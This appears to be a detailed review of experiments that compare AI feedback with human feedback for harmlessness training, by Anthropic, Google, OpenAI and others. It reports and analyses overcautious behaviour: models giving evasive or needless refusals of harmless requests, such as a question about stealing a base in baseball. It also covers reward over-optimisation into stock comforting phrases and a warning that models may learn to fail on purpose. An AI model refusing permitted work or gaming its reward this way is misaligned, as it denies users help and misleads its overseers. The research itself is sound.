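Crowdworkers compared the models by chatting with two at once and choosing between their responses at each turn. Anthropic collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots, which were models of different kinds and sizes saved at different points in training. If the harmlessness comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot would appear in about 680 of them, enough to estimate its Elo score to within roughly 25 points.

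The AI-feedback models were significantly more harmless than the human-feedback and revision models. They were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, so their greater harmlessness did not come simply from being less helpful. Labelling with step-by-step reasoning made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The DeepLearning.AI article *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models* puts the helpfulness scores at around 110 for the AI-feedback model, 100 for the human-feedback model and 145 for the helpful-only model. The AI-feedback model's 10-point lead over the human-feedback model is well within the margin of error and equates to winning about 51 percent of comparisons. The helpful-only model's 35-point lead over the AI-feedback model equates to winning about 55 percent.

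Criticism and revision alone produced a model that was more harmless than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than the human-feedback model and less helpful than either. Only after the second stage did the model become more harmless than the human-feedback model. That stage also used human labels for helpfulness, but these probably did not cause the improvement, because the helpful-only model became more harmful as it trained on such labels. The AI labels therefore seem to have made the model more harmless, at least by the raters' standard.

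The paper also scores each model separately on a scale from 0 to 4. The scale comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, in which crowdworkers rated their success in making a model say something bad. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers made about 80 percent of the attacks, so the ratings largely reflect a small group's idea of success.

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict these ratings and used it to score 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. The helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the human-feedback and AI-feedback models both became steadily less harmful. In discussing these scores, they do not claim that AI feedback worked better than human feedback, and they warn that the scale may be poorly calibrated because workers had their own ways of grading.

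Late in training, the human-feedback model's harmlessness Elo fell while its 0–4 score kept improving. Bai and colleagues suspect the model was becoming more evasive. A curt refusal would score well on the 0–4 scale because someone trying to provoke a harmful response would count it as a failed attack. In the Elo comparisons, however, raters had instructions to prefer an explanation when both responses were similarly harmless.

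### How the rater instructions affect the comparison

The instruction to prefer explanations could produce a large Elo lead without any difference in harm. Suppose neither of two models ever gives a harmful response, but one curtly refuses half of the prompts while the other always explains itself. If raters care only about harm, they have no reason to prefer either model, and the scores come out equal. If they prefer explanations, the second model wins every comparison on the half with curt refusals and, on average, half of the rest. That is 75 percent overall, which corresponds to a lead of

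400 · log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 191 Elo points.

If the first model curtly refused only a fifth of the prompts, the lead would still be about 70 points.

The paper's sample responses suggest that this effect was important. The human-feedback model flatly refused seven of the sixteen prompts. These included the question about stealing groceries, but also questions about why so many prisoners are Black or Brown and what the best career path for a woman is. The AI-feedback model replied fully to all sixteen. It objected to the theft because stealing harms employees and customers, then suggested assistance programmes, finding a job or asking family for help.

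Sixteen examples are too few to establish how often either model refused, but Bai and colleagues conclude from their samples that the AI-feedback model is "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive". Its lead in harmlessness Elo may therefore come more from how it declined harmful requests than from how often it complied with them.

This is still an improvement. A user who asks about careers deserves an answer, and an explanation is more useful than a stock refusal even when the request is harmful. But the human-feedback model was trained on labels that probably favoured evasion, and Anthropic then tested it with raters who were told to penalise evasion. The AI labeller's instructions were closer to those given to the raters. Five of its sixteen principles mention helpfulness or favour a friendlier or more thoughtful answer.

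In a policy memo, Anthropic treats evasiveness as a problem with human feedback because crowdworkers often reward evasive responses. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that this preference is inherent in human judgment. The test raters were also people, and according to Bai and colleagues, changing the raters' instructions was enough to lower the human-feedback model's scores. Crowdworkers given the same instructions could presumably have produced training labels that favoured explanations. In their April paper, Bai and colleagues had hoped to collect roughly such labels by asking workers to choose the best response instead of the worst. The December experiment did not include a model trained on such labels.

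### Other differences between the models

The source of the harmlessness labels was only one of several differences between the two policies.

| | Human-feedback model | AI-feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction for labelling | Choose the more harmful response | Choose the better response by one of sixteen principles |
| Source of the labelled responses | Mostly earlier 52-billion-parameter models | The revision model |
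| Harmlessness comparisons | About 44,000 in the April dataset | 182,831 |
| Form of the labels | Hard | Soft, or clamped after reasoning |
| Start of reinforcement learning | Pretrained model | Revision model |

The source of the responses matters because a reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data. The human labels covered responses from older models, while the AI labels covered responses from the same model that was then trained with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspected that this match would improve the results, at least early in training.

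An experiment in the April paper shows how much responses from newer models can help. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from their earliest model and another on a dataset of the same size, in which two-thirds of the comparisons were between newer models' responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, although people had labelled all the comparisons in both datasets. The experiment covered only helpfulness, but there is no obvious reason why harmlessness would be different.

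The difference in the number of labels is harder to judge. In the December paper, Bai and colleagues give no total for the human harmlessness comparisons, but say these date from the same period as the April data. If the total was still about 44,000, the AI-feedback model had roughly four times as many. Harmlessness also made up 57 percent of its comparisons, compared with about a quarter for the human-feedback model. A larger share of harmlessness data could make a policy more cautious regardless of who labelled it. But in April, Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models were much less sensitive to these proportions, so the difference probably mattered less at 52 billion parameters than it would have in a small model.

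The starting point is probably more important. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the policy sometimes shows. The revision model had already learned from hundreds of thousands of responses that declined harmful requests and explained why, while the human-feedback model started as a plain pretrained model. The paper doesn't include a policy that started from the revision model and was trained on human labels, or one that started from the pretrained model and was trained on AI labels. These would have helped to separate the effect of the starting point from that of the labels.

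Anthropic also used different workers for the December tests. They came from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, while those who provided the training labels had been recruited mainly through Mechanical Turk and Upwork. If the two groups had different ideas of harm, this would have put the human-feedback model at a further disadvantage, because its reward model was trained to predict the earlier workers' choices.

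AI feedback had at least one disadvantage in this experiment. The labellers were 2022 language models, and a stronger labeller might have given better results even if nothing else had changed.

### Did AI feedback equal or exceed human feedback?

Bai and colleagues summarise their result as "equaling or exceeding" the performance of human feedback on harmlessness. Elsewhere they make a narrower claim, which is well supported, that crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to models trained on previously collected human labels. Those models used a method and labels that Anthropic had from earlier in 2022. The new assistant showed no noticeable loss of helpfulness.

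The Anthropic paper reports crowdworkers' comparisons between models trained with human labels and models trained with AI labels, but in none of them was the labeller the only difference. Such a comparison would be needed to show that a model's judgments are as good for training as people's. Lee and colleagues, who later ran their own comparison at Google, wrote that the paper "did not directly compare" human and AI feedback, which is too harsh if taken literally.

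Some of the differences could count as advantages of AI feedback for a developer. Labelling 182,831 new pairs with a model is easier than paying people to label that many every time the policy changes. A developer can also correct a bad instruction by rewriting a principle and running the labeller again, whereas Anthropic was still using human labels that it knew favoured evasion. Bai and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for developing the method. On this view, the experiment compares two ways of running a project, and the AI-based one did better.

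The argument is weaker for the starting model, because a developer could use criticism and revision to prepare a model and then collect human labels on its responses. The low cost of the AI labels also doesn't show that they were better. A team with the money to collect new human labels under better instructions would learn little from the experiment about whether to do so.

### Harshness and stock phrases

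Models trained too much on AI feedback sometimes responded to harmful prompts too harshly, or included the same comforting phrases whatever the subject. Bai and colleagues give "you are valid, valued, and cared for" as a typical example. When a user asked whether white people were superior to other races, an overtrained model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen.

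The policy had learned to use wording that the reward model scored highly in almost any context, which is the over-optimisation described earlier. A kind sentence at the end of a response may well make it the better of two, especially under a principle that favours the more polite or friendly one, but that doesn't mean every response should end that way.

Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive responses, which seemed to help but didn't eliminate them. Four of the sixteen sample responses from the AI-feedback model include the words "I'm here to support you", including the one to the user who wanted to shoplift. In another, a user asks whether Asians can be trusted, and the model lectures them on stereotypes and suggests therapy.

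Human feedback had led to a similar problem. Earlier in the April project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They blamed optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The stock phrases are therefore weak evidence against AI labels in particular.

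### Later repetitions

An early follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), extended the method to models with 175 billion parameters. It compared a policy trained on AI harmlessness labels with one trained on AI labels of what was good for humanity. Both started from the same partly trained helpful-only model, which removes the problem of unequal starting points, but neither was trained on human harmlessness labels.

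Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages with Meta's open model Llama 3-8B. The model criticised and rewrote its own responses, then was fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the rewrites. Zhang next trained it by direct preference optimisation on about 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by GPT-4o. The attack success rate on a set of harmful requests was 42 percent, compared with 71 percent for a version of the same model that had only been trained to follow instructions.

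The average score on a test of general conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The score dropped by a full point in the second turn but only about 0.2 in the first. Some responses also ended with repeated sentences thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang traced this to rewrites that contained repeated emojis, which the model had learned to imitate by repeating sentences.

Zhang concludes that small models may not write well enough to improve themselves in this way. One training run with uncleaned data is weak evidence for this, since filtering out the emojis might have prevented the worst of the problem. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) also reports differences between small models in tests of criticism and revision on harmful prompts. Only R1-Llama, a Llama model trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, consistently turned blunt refusals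 into polite ones with an explanation.

Zhang's experiment confirms that the recipe can make a much newer model more harmless, and that it can still reduce helpfulness to some extent. However, the experiment did not include a model trained on human harmlessness labels, so the reduction from 71 to 42 percent does not show whether people would have been better or worse labellers than GPT-4o.

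## Google's 2023 experiment with the same pairs and two sets of labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google took response pairs that people had already labelled, had a model label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. The Anthropic experiment lacked this kind of comparison. The final version of their paper appeared in 2024 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), which builds on their work, calls their study the first thorough comparison of RLHF and RLAIF.

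### The design

The pairs came from harmless-base, a part of Anthropic's public dataset with a little over 40,000 training comparisons. Lee and colleagues kept the crowdworkers' original labels for the human-feedback policy. For the AI-feedback policy, they had PaLM 2 Large label every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Everything after the labelling was the same for both sets of labels. Both reward models and both policies started from the same instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the family. The policies trained on the same prompts, with the same penalty for drifting from the starting model. They used a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a response more likely if its reward is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. In Anthropic's experiment, the number of labels, the source of the responses and the starting model had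 all differed.

The two labellers also answered nearly the same question. Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response, and Google prompted PaLM 2 to "choose the most harmful response". Neither received a definition of harm. The AI-feedback policy therefore didn't benefit from a better-written instruction, as Anthropic's may have.

A smaller difference is that the human labels were hard and the AI labels were soft. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that softening doubtful labels reduces the damage from incorrect ones, so the AI labels may have benefited from being soft. Training a third policy on softened human labels would have tested this.

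The other difference favoured the human labels. Anthropic's crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest preference. PaLM 2 therefore labelled only pairs that a person had found reasonably easy to decide. The same problem arises in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), which trains a policy on a rule-based labeller's labels and again on a model judge's labels for the same pairs. The rule-based labeller had determined which pairs to keep, so the judge's labels were never used with pairs the judge had selected.

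### Harmless rates

Human raters gave the three policies these harmless rates.

| Policy | Harmless rate | Harmful share | Harmless rate after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| Trained on human labels | 76% | 24% | 78% |
| Trained on AI labels | 88% | 12% | 91% |

The AI-feedback policy gave half as many harmful responses as the human-feedback policy, a difference of 12 percentage points. Training on human labels removed a third of the starting model's harmful responses, and training on AI labels removed two-thirds.

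Lee and colleagues corrected for length because raters often judge longer responses differently. They fitted a regression for tasks in which raters compared two responses, predicting the winner from the ratio of the lengths, and used its prediction for responses of equal length. For harmlessness, they estimated how each policy would have scored if its responses had matched the starting model's average length. Both trained policies scored slightly higher after the correction, and the gap between them grew from 12 to 13 points.

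Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, but Lee and colleagues call the correction imperfect because it depends on the regression having captured the effect of length correctly. The correction also cannot separate length from content. Refusing a request often makes the response short, and adjusting for that length does not show how the policy would have handled the request otherwise.

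The paper describes the AI-feedback policy as better on harmlessness. In their ICML slides, the team claimed more cautiously that RLAIF performs "on par" with RLHF on all three tasks they tested.

### How precise is the 12-point difference?

Lee and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but they do not say how many harmlessness ratings they collected. Across all tasks, they had about 2,000 sets of responses, each containing one prompt and the responses of several policies. Three people rated each set, which gave about 18,000 ratings of individual responses.

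The test prompts for harmlessness came from a third of Anthropic's test set of about 2,000 examples, so there were at most about 700 different prompts. The table shows how the 95 percent margin of error depends on the number of prompts used.

| Prompts rated | Margin of error for the 12-point difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 10.5 points |
| 200 | ± 7.4 points |
| 400 | ± 5.3 points |
| 700 | ± 4.0 points |

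With 700 prompts, the true difference would probably be at least 8 points, but with 100 it could be under 2. The calculation counts each prompt once and treats the two policies' results as independent. The real margins would be narrower if the same prompts tended to draw harmful responses from both policies, and Lee and colleagues used a test that accounts for such pairing.

These margins leave out the variation between training runs. The paper reports one policy for each set of labels, and a second run with the same labels would have given a somewhat different policy. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated each experiment in *Curriculum-RLAIF* five times, using GPT-4o as the judge, and their results give an idea of the size of this variation. With conventional AI feedback, a small Google model beat its own starting point on harmlessness in 83 percent of comparisons, give or take 4 points.

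Win rates and harmless rates are different measures, so the figure does not apply directly. But if Lee and colleagues' policies varied by a similar amount, the difference between two single runs would typically be off by 5 or 6 points. The observed difference is about twice that, so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Summaries and helpful dialogue

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue, and found no significant difference between AI and human labels on either task. The table shows how often raters preferred the first policy to the second, with the length-corrected figure in brackets.

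| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human feedback against starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Length mattered much more for summaries. Both trained policies wrote summaries of just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model, and correcting for length removed about half of their advantage over it.

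Lee and colleagues also read some of the summaries. The human-feedback policy sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference in quality. The paper does not report a similar reading of the harmlessness responses, where the ratings differed most.

One likely reason that AI labels did better only on harmlessness is that the human harmlessness labels were poor. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, the audit of Anthropic's dataset, classified about 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless in a pair. Only 11.8 percent were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.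 The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

These figures describe the responses, which were the same for both labellers. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) has evidence about the labels. It sorted about 2,300 harmless-base pairs, discarded 1,023, mostly as toxic, and kept 799 as "same" and 485 as "opposite". If "opposite" means that the corrected label reverses the original one, the crowdworkers chose wrongly in 38 percent of the usable pairs. That would fit the 63 percent agreement that Anthropic's researchers found when they checked a sample of the crowdworkers' labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used an automatic tool to check the whole dataset, including the helpfulness part, and flagged 39 percent of the labels as suspect.

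The experiment shows that a model's labels can be better for training than a particular set of quickly collected human labels. Labels from careful labellers with clear guidelines would have been harder to improve on.

### Why did the less accurate reward model train the safer policy?

Lee and colleagues measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response people preferred in pairs held out from training.

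| Task | Reward model trained on AI labels | Reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |

The reward models trained on human labels had an advantage because the test labels came from the same source as their training labels. For harmlessness, the gap is only 2.4 points, and chance could account for much of it. It is still surprising that a reward model no better at predicting people's choices produced a policy that gave half as many harmful responses.

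The human labels may be a bad standard. Assuming again that "opposite" means reversed, a reward model that always made the corrected choice would match only 62 percent of the original labels on the 1,284 pairs that *Elephant in the Room* kept. By that measure, it would look worse than either of Lee and colleagues' reward models.

It also matters which pairs a reward model gets wrong. If both responses give instructions for a crime, it makes little difference which one scores higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that only 30 percent of pairs contain one clearly harmful and one clearly harmless response.

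| Reward model trained on | Agreement on the clear 30% | Agreement on the other 70% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 80% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| AI labels | 90% | 61.0% | 69.7% |

The overall figures match the real ones, but the second reward model would be much better at steering a policy away from harm. This is plausible because Lin and colleagues found that when Llama 3.3 70B labelled pairs of summaries, it disagreed with people more often on pairs they had been less confident about. Nobody has published the same breakdown for Lee and colleagues' harmlessness labels.

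A third possibility is that the AI labels gave a stronger training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's responses very similar scores, however accurately it ranks them. Noisy labels push scores together. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), randomly reversing some labels hardly changed the accuracy of reward models but made them less confident. Confidence fell especially quickly with Anthropic's dataset, which suggests its labels were already noisy.

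This explanation works only if training stopped early. Lee and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 0.95 and the drift penalty a weight of 0.05, so the multiplier given earlier for the odds of the better response, e^(gap/β), becomes e^(19 × gap). Even a gap of 0.2 would multiply those odds by about 45. With enough training, random noise in the human labels would have had little effect, and the remaining harmful responses would probably come from systematic errors. The paper doesn't report how far either policy had moved from the starting model, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

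### Could the AI-feedback policy just have refused more?

Raters marked each response only as harmful or harmless, so refusing could not lower a policy's harmlessness score. The starting model gave harmful responses to 36 percent of the prompts, compared with 24 percent for the policy trained on human labels and 12 percent for the policy trained on AI labels. The starting model would have matched the human-label policy's result if it had refused a third of all prompts at random and answered the rest as before. Refusing two-thirds would have matched the AI-label policy's result.

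There is no evidence that the policies refused at random, and reinforcement learning would be unlikely to teach them to. But the harmless rate does not show whether needless refusals account for some of the improvement. Most of the test prompts were attempts to provoke harm, so many refusals would have been appropriate. Other prompts in the dataset were innocuous, such as one crowdworker's question about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

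The training also did little to encourage helpfulness, because the harmlessness runs included no helpfulness comparisons. Only the drift penalty and any incidental preference in the labels would have discouraged unnecessary refusals.

The examples in the labelling prompt did not help either. In the first, a user asks how to embezzle money. One response describes a method and the other is "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?" The prompt correctly marks the first response as more harmful, but the preferred response is evasive, and the audit would have classified it as a failure. In the second example, a user wants to install ransomware on somebody's computer. One response recommends taking control of the computer with a remote-access program, and the other describes ransomware and explains how to protect against it. Neither example includes a response that declines and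 gives a reason.

The crowdworkers' labels had the same weakness, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* warns that models trained on them could learn to fail on purpose. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often each harmlessness policy refused ordinary requests, or have people rate how helpful its responses were, so it is unknown whether the AI labels made this weakness better or worse.

### The labeller and the choice of checkpoints

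The labeller was much larger than the policy. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels can be seen as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The harmlessness result therefore shows that labels from a large model can be used to train a smaller one, but a company training its most capable model has no larger model to use as a labeller.

PaLM 2 also had no constitution. Its whole instruction was one line naming its role and one asking for the more harmful response, followed by the two examples. The result is therefore evidence for AI feedback in general, but provides little evidence about whether written principles improve it.

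Lee and colleagues used some human labels to choose the AI labeller's prompt, keeping the one whose labels agreed best with the crowdworkers'. The differences between prompts were small, so the choice probably had little effect. Still, the paper's description of RLAIF as an alternative that "does not depend on human annotation" is slightly too strong for this experiment.

A language model also helped to choose the final version of each policy. The team picked four high-reward checkpoints (saved versions) from each training run. The model compared their responses with the starting model's, and the researchers read about a dozen examples before choosing one. The procedure was the same for both policies, but it may have favoured the one trained on AI labels if the model comparing responses and the model that produced the labels had similar preferences. People provided the final ratings, so any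 such bias could affect only the choice among the four checkpoints.

### Variants not tested on harmlessness

The paper is also known for three further experiments, none of which covered harmlessness.

In the first, PaLM 2 Extra-Small labelled the summaries for a policy of its own size. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when the large model did the labelling. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), even though the small model's labels matched human preferences much less often than the large model's did.

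The second experiment removed the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the labeller reads each new response during training and rates it from 1 to 10. The program uses the probability of every possible rating. If the labeller gives a 7 a probability of 0.3, an 8 a probability of 0.5 and a 9 a probability of 0.2, the score is

0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9

and the program then rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. A reward model learns from responses written before the policy changed, so its scores can become less reliable as training goes on. Direct scoring avoids this problem. With the small model as the labeller, raters preferred the policy to the starting model 74 percent of the time for summaries and 66 percent for helpful dialogue. In the dialogue experiment, the labeller and the starting policy were the very same model.

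In the third experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The summarising policy beat the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for human labels alone. The difference was again not significant.

These results may not carry over to harmlessness, since a small AI labeller may lack the specialist knowledge to recognise some harms. Lee and colleagues advise extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, and say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in those fields.

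### Cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that in 2023 a human label for summaries cost $0.67, about eleven times as much as an AI label, which cost $0.06.

The cost estimate for AI labels uses OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, although PaLM 2 did the labelling in the experiment. Each label required two passes, one for each order of the two summaries, with about 830 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 61 of written reasoning per pass. The estimate for human labels uses the price of Google's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words, for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. At these rates, 40,000 labels would cost about $2,400 from a model and $26,800 from people.

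The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts instead of crowdworkers, and setting up the AI labeller. Harmlessness labels would have had different costs, because the model labelled those pairs without writing out its reasoning, and Anthropic's crowdworkers had to hold the conversations as well as judge them.

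## Later experiments with detailed rules and with mixed human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues asked their AI labeller for one overall judgment of harm and had it label every pair. In some later experiments, a model instead answers narrow questions about a response, and fixed rules combine the answers. In others, people label the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong. Only two of these later experiments, one at OpenAI and one at Microsoft, also trained a policy on human labels alone for comparison.

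### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the labeller to decide what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted to settle in advance which requests OpenAI's models should refuse, and in what style. Their experimental policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and it assigned each request one of three types of response:

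- A **hard refusal** is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request for malware calls for one.
- A **soft refusal** acknowledges the user's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. It is meant for users who say they want to harm themselves or ask how to.
- **Compliance** is a full answer. It is the right response to a request to classify a hateful text, or to write a story in which a character commits suicide.

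The grading model gives yes-or-no answers to short statements about a response, rather than rating its overall quality. These statements, which the paper calls propositions, include that the response contains an apology, criticises the user or includes disallowed content. The program records the probability of a yes for each proposition. It also estimates how likely the response is to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. To do this, it multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define each class and rescales the results to add up to one.

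The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and revised the grader's prompts until it did well on them. The largest grader's accuracy averaged 93.6 percent across the propositions. It was best at spotting threatening language (99.6 percent) and worst at judging whether a response was complete and accurate (82.9 percent). These figures may slightly overstate the grader's accuracy, because they come from the responses used to improve its prompts.

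A weighted sum turns the grader's answers into a reward:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_N φ_N

Each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is its weight. The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons that included no unsafe requests. For hard refusals, N is 20 (15 propositions and the five classes).

To set the weights, a helpful-only model wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, one response was an ideal refusal, two were flawed refusals and one contained the disallowed content. The rules ranked the four, and the program adjusted the weights to reduce this loss for every pair:

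loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. The calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights to adjust.

### One request through the rules

One of the paper's sample requests is "How to create a bomb", which calls for a hard refusal. The helpful-only model refused but added a lecture about dangerous weapons, which the paper marks as a judgemental refusal. The policy trained with the rules apologised and declined in a single sentence, which counts as ideal.

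The table shows how the reward could separate these responses from one that gives instructions. The numbers are invented, and only four of the 20 features appear.

| Feature | Weight | Short refusal | Refusal with a lecture | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an apology | +0.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Says it cannot help | +1.0 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Judges the user | −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
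| Contains disallowed content | −4.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 1.41 | 0.06 | −3.93 |
| **Helpfulness reward** | | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| **Total reward** | | 1.61 | 0.66 | −2.43 |

The helpfulness reward alone would rank the instructions first, but adding the rules puts them last by a wide margin. The short refusal scores 0.95 higher than the lecture, slightly less than the required margin of 1, so that pair still has a loss of 0.05 and further fitting would increase the penalty for judging the user.

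During reinforcement learning, the program calculates this total for every new response to a safety-related prompt, so no separate safety reward model has to learn the rules from examples first.

Under these rules, a refusal that mentions the law or ethics is flawed, and an ideal one contains only the apology and the statement of inability. Anthropic had wanted almost the opposite, a model that explains its objections. Each AI-trained policy learned to refuse in the style that the company's instructions favoured, so how a policy refuses is poor evidence about whether people or models make better labellers.

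### How the rules compared with human labels

OpenAI's human labellers were much better prepared than the crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's dataset. They knew the policy and had labelled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt they collected four responses, rated them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines and supplied an ideal response.

Even so, the first policy trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. This happened because only a third of the harmless prompts had a needless refusal among their four responses, so the reward model's training data contained about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model then scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues added a stock refusal to the responses for every harmless prompt and trained a second policy, which became their human-feedback baseline.

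The table compares the largest models. For the middle two columns, members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. The last column gives each model's automatic score on 790 risky requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Policy | Responses with no unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Unsafe responses to risky requests |
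|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 30.7% |
| Human feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 4.0% |

The policy trained on human feedback was safer, but it refused far more harmless requests than the policy trained with rules. For example, when a user asked for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the human-feedback policy refused, while the rule-trained policy answered that success depends on several factors, including the runner's skills.

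The paper describes the two policies as comparably safe, which is a generous reading of the results. The automatic score in the last column uses the same kind of propositions as the training, but two other classifiers also found unsafe content about four times as often in the rule-trained policy's responses (4.1 and 4.8 percent) as in the human-feedback policy's (1.0 and 1.2 percent).

The 97.3 percent figure also looks better than it is, because it covers all of the roughly 350 requests in the human evaluation, and only 70 of those called for a hard refusal. The figure implies about ten unsafe responses. If all of them were answers to those 70 requests, the policy failed on about one in seven.

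The paper's headline result combines the two middle columns into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × safe × answered / (safe + answered)

This gives 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for human feedback and 95.8 for the helpful-only model, which had no safety training and produced unsafe content in response to almost a third of the risky requests. In this score, a point of unsafe content counts as much as a point of over-refusal. Based on the human evaluation, a developer who considers unsafe content more than about 4.5 times as bad as over-refusal would choose the human-feedback policy.

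### Was the labeller responsible?

Both sides of OpenAI's comparison used the same detailed policy, which removes the largest weakness of Anthropic's experiment. But the judgments were used differently in training. The human ratings made up about 1 percent of the training data for a reward model that otherwise learned about helpfulness, whereas the grader's answers went directly into the reward. Every needless refusal therefore lowered the rule-trained model's reward, while the other model's training depended on the reward model having learned when to refuse from a small number of examples.

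People also labelled fewer of the 5,871 training prompts as harmless (2,679) than the automatic labelling used with the rules did (2,855), so the rule-trained policy was rewarded for answering slightly more prompts. Mu and colleagues found that the balance between harmless and harmful prompts clearly shifts a policy between safety and over-refusal, but a difference of this size probably explains only a little of the gap.

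In a further test, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human labels cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points in medium-sized models. The rules can evidently correct excessive caution that a reward model has learned from human labels, but better-balanced human labels might have done the same.

Mu and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of the policy's starting point, which Anthropic had not done. Their rule-trained policy had first been fine-tuned on ideal responses written by the helpful-only model. The table shows medium-sized policies trained with and without the reward, and with and without this fine-tuning. Two column headings in the paper's raw results appear to be swapped, so the table's labels follow the paper's text.

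| Training | Responses with no unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Ideal responses only | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Rules only | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Both | 94.5% | 93.7% |

The rules account for most of the safety gain, and the ideal responses mainly reduce the over-refusal that the rules cause when used alone.

With a small grader, the trained model was about as safe as with a large one but refused more harmless requests. The method still depended on people for the policy, the propositions, the 518 checked responses and all of the helpfulness labels. The grader's task was to identify features of a text, which is much easier than deciding what is harmful.

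### Fixed rules compared with an AI judge

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, from October 2026, comes close to testing whether narrow questions work better than an overall judgment by the same model, which OpenAI's experiment did not test. Its labeller, Llama 3.3 70B, records a prompt's topic, whether the prompt asks for a method or for step-by-step instructions, and whether the response refuses or gives substantive information. Eight fixed rules turn these attributes into a verdict. For example, if a prompt on a sensitive topic asks for steps, the rules count a refusal as justified and a substantive answer as harmful compliance.

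A fixed ranking of the verdicts then produces the preference label. Anyone can recalculate a label from the stored attributes and find which step went wrong, which is hardly possible with a judge's one-letter answer. The attributes can still be wrong, and the rules can mark a good response as harmful because they do not distinguish dangerous instructions from a detailed safe alternative.

The paper compares a policy trained on these labels with one trained on labels from the same Llama model acting as an ordinary judge. Both refused about 85 percent of toxic requests. The policy trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5 percent of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 45.6 percent for the other policy. That agrees with OpenAI's finding that explicit rules can limit over-refusal, but the rules were also used to select the training pairs, which may have improved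 the first policy's results. The experiment had no baseline trained on human labels.

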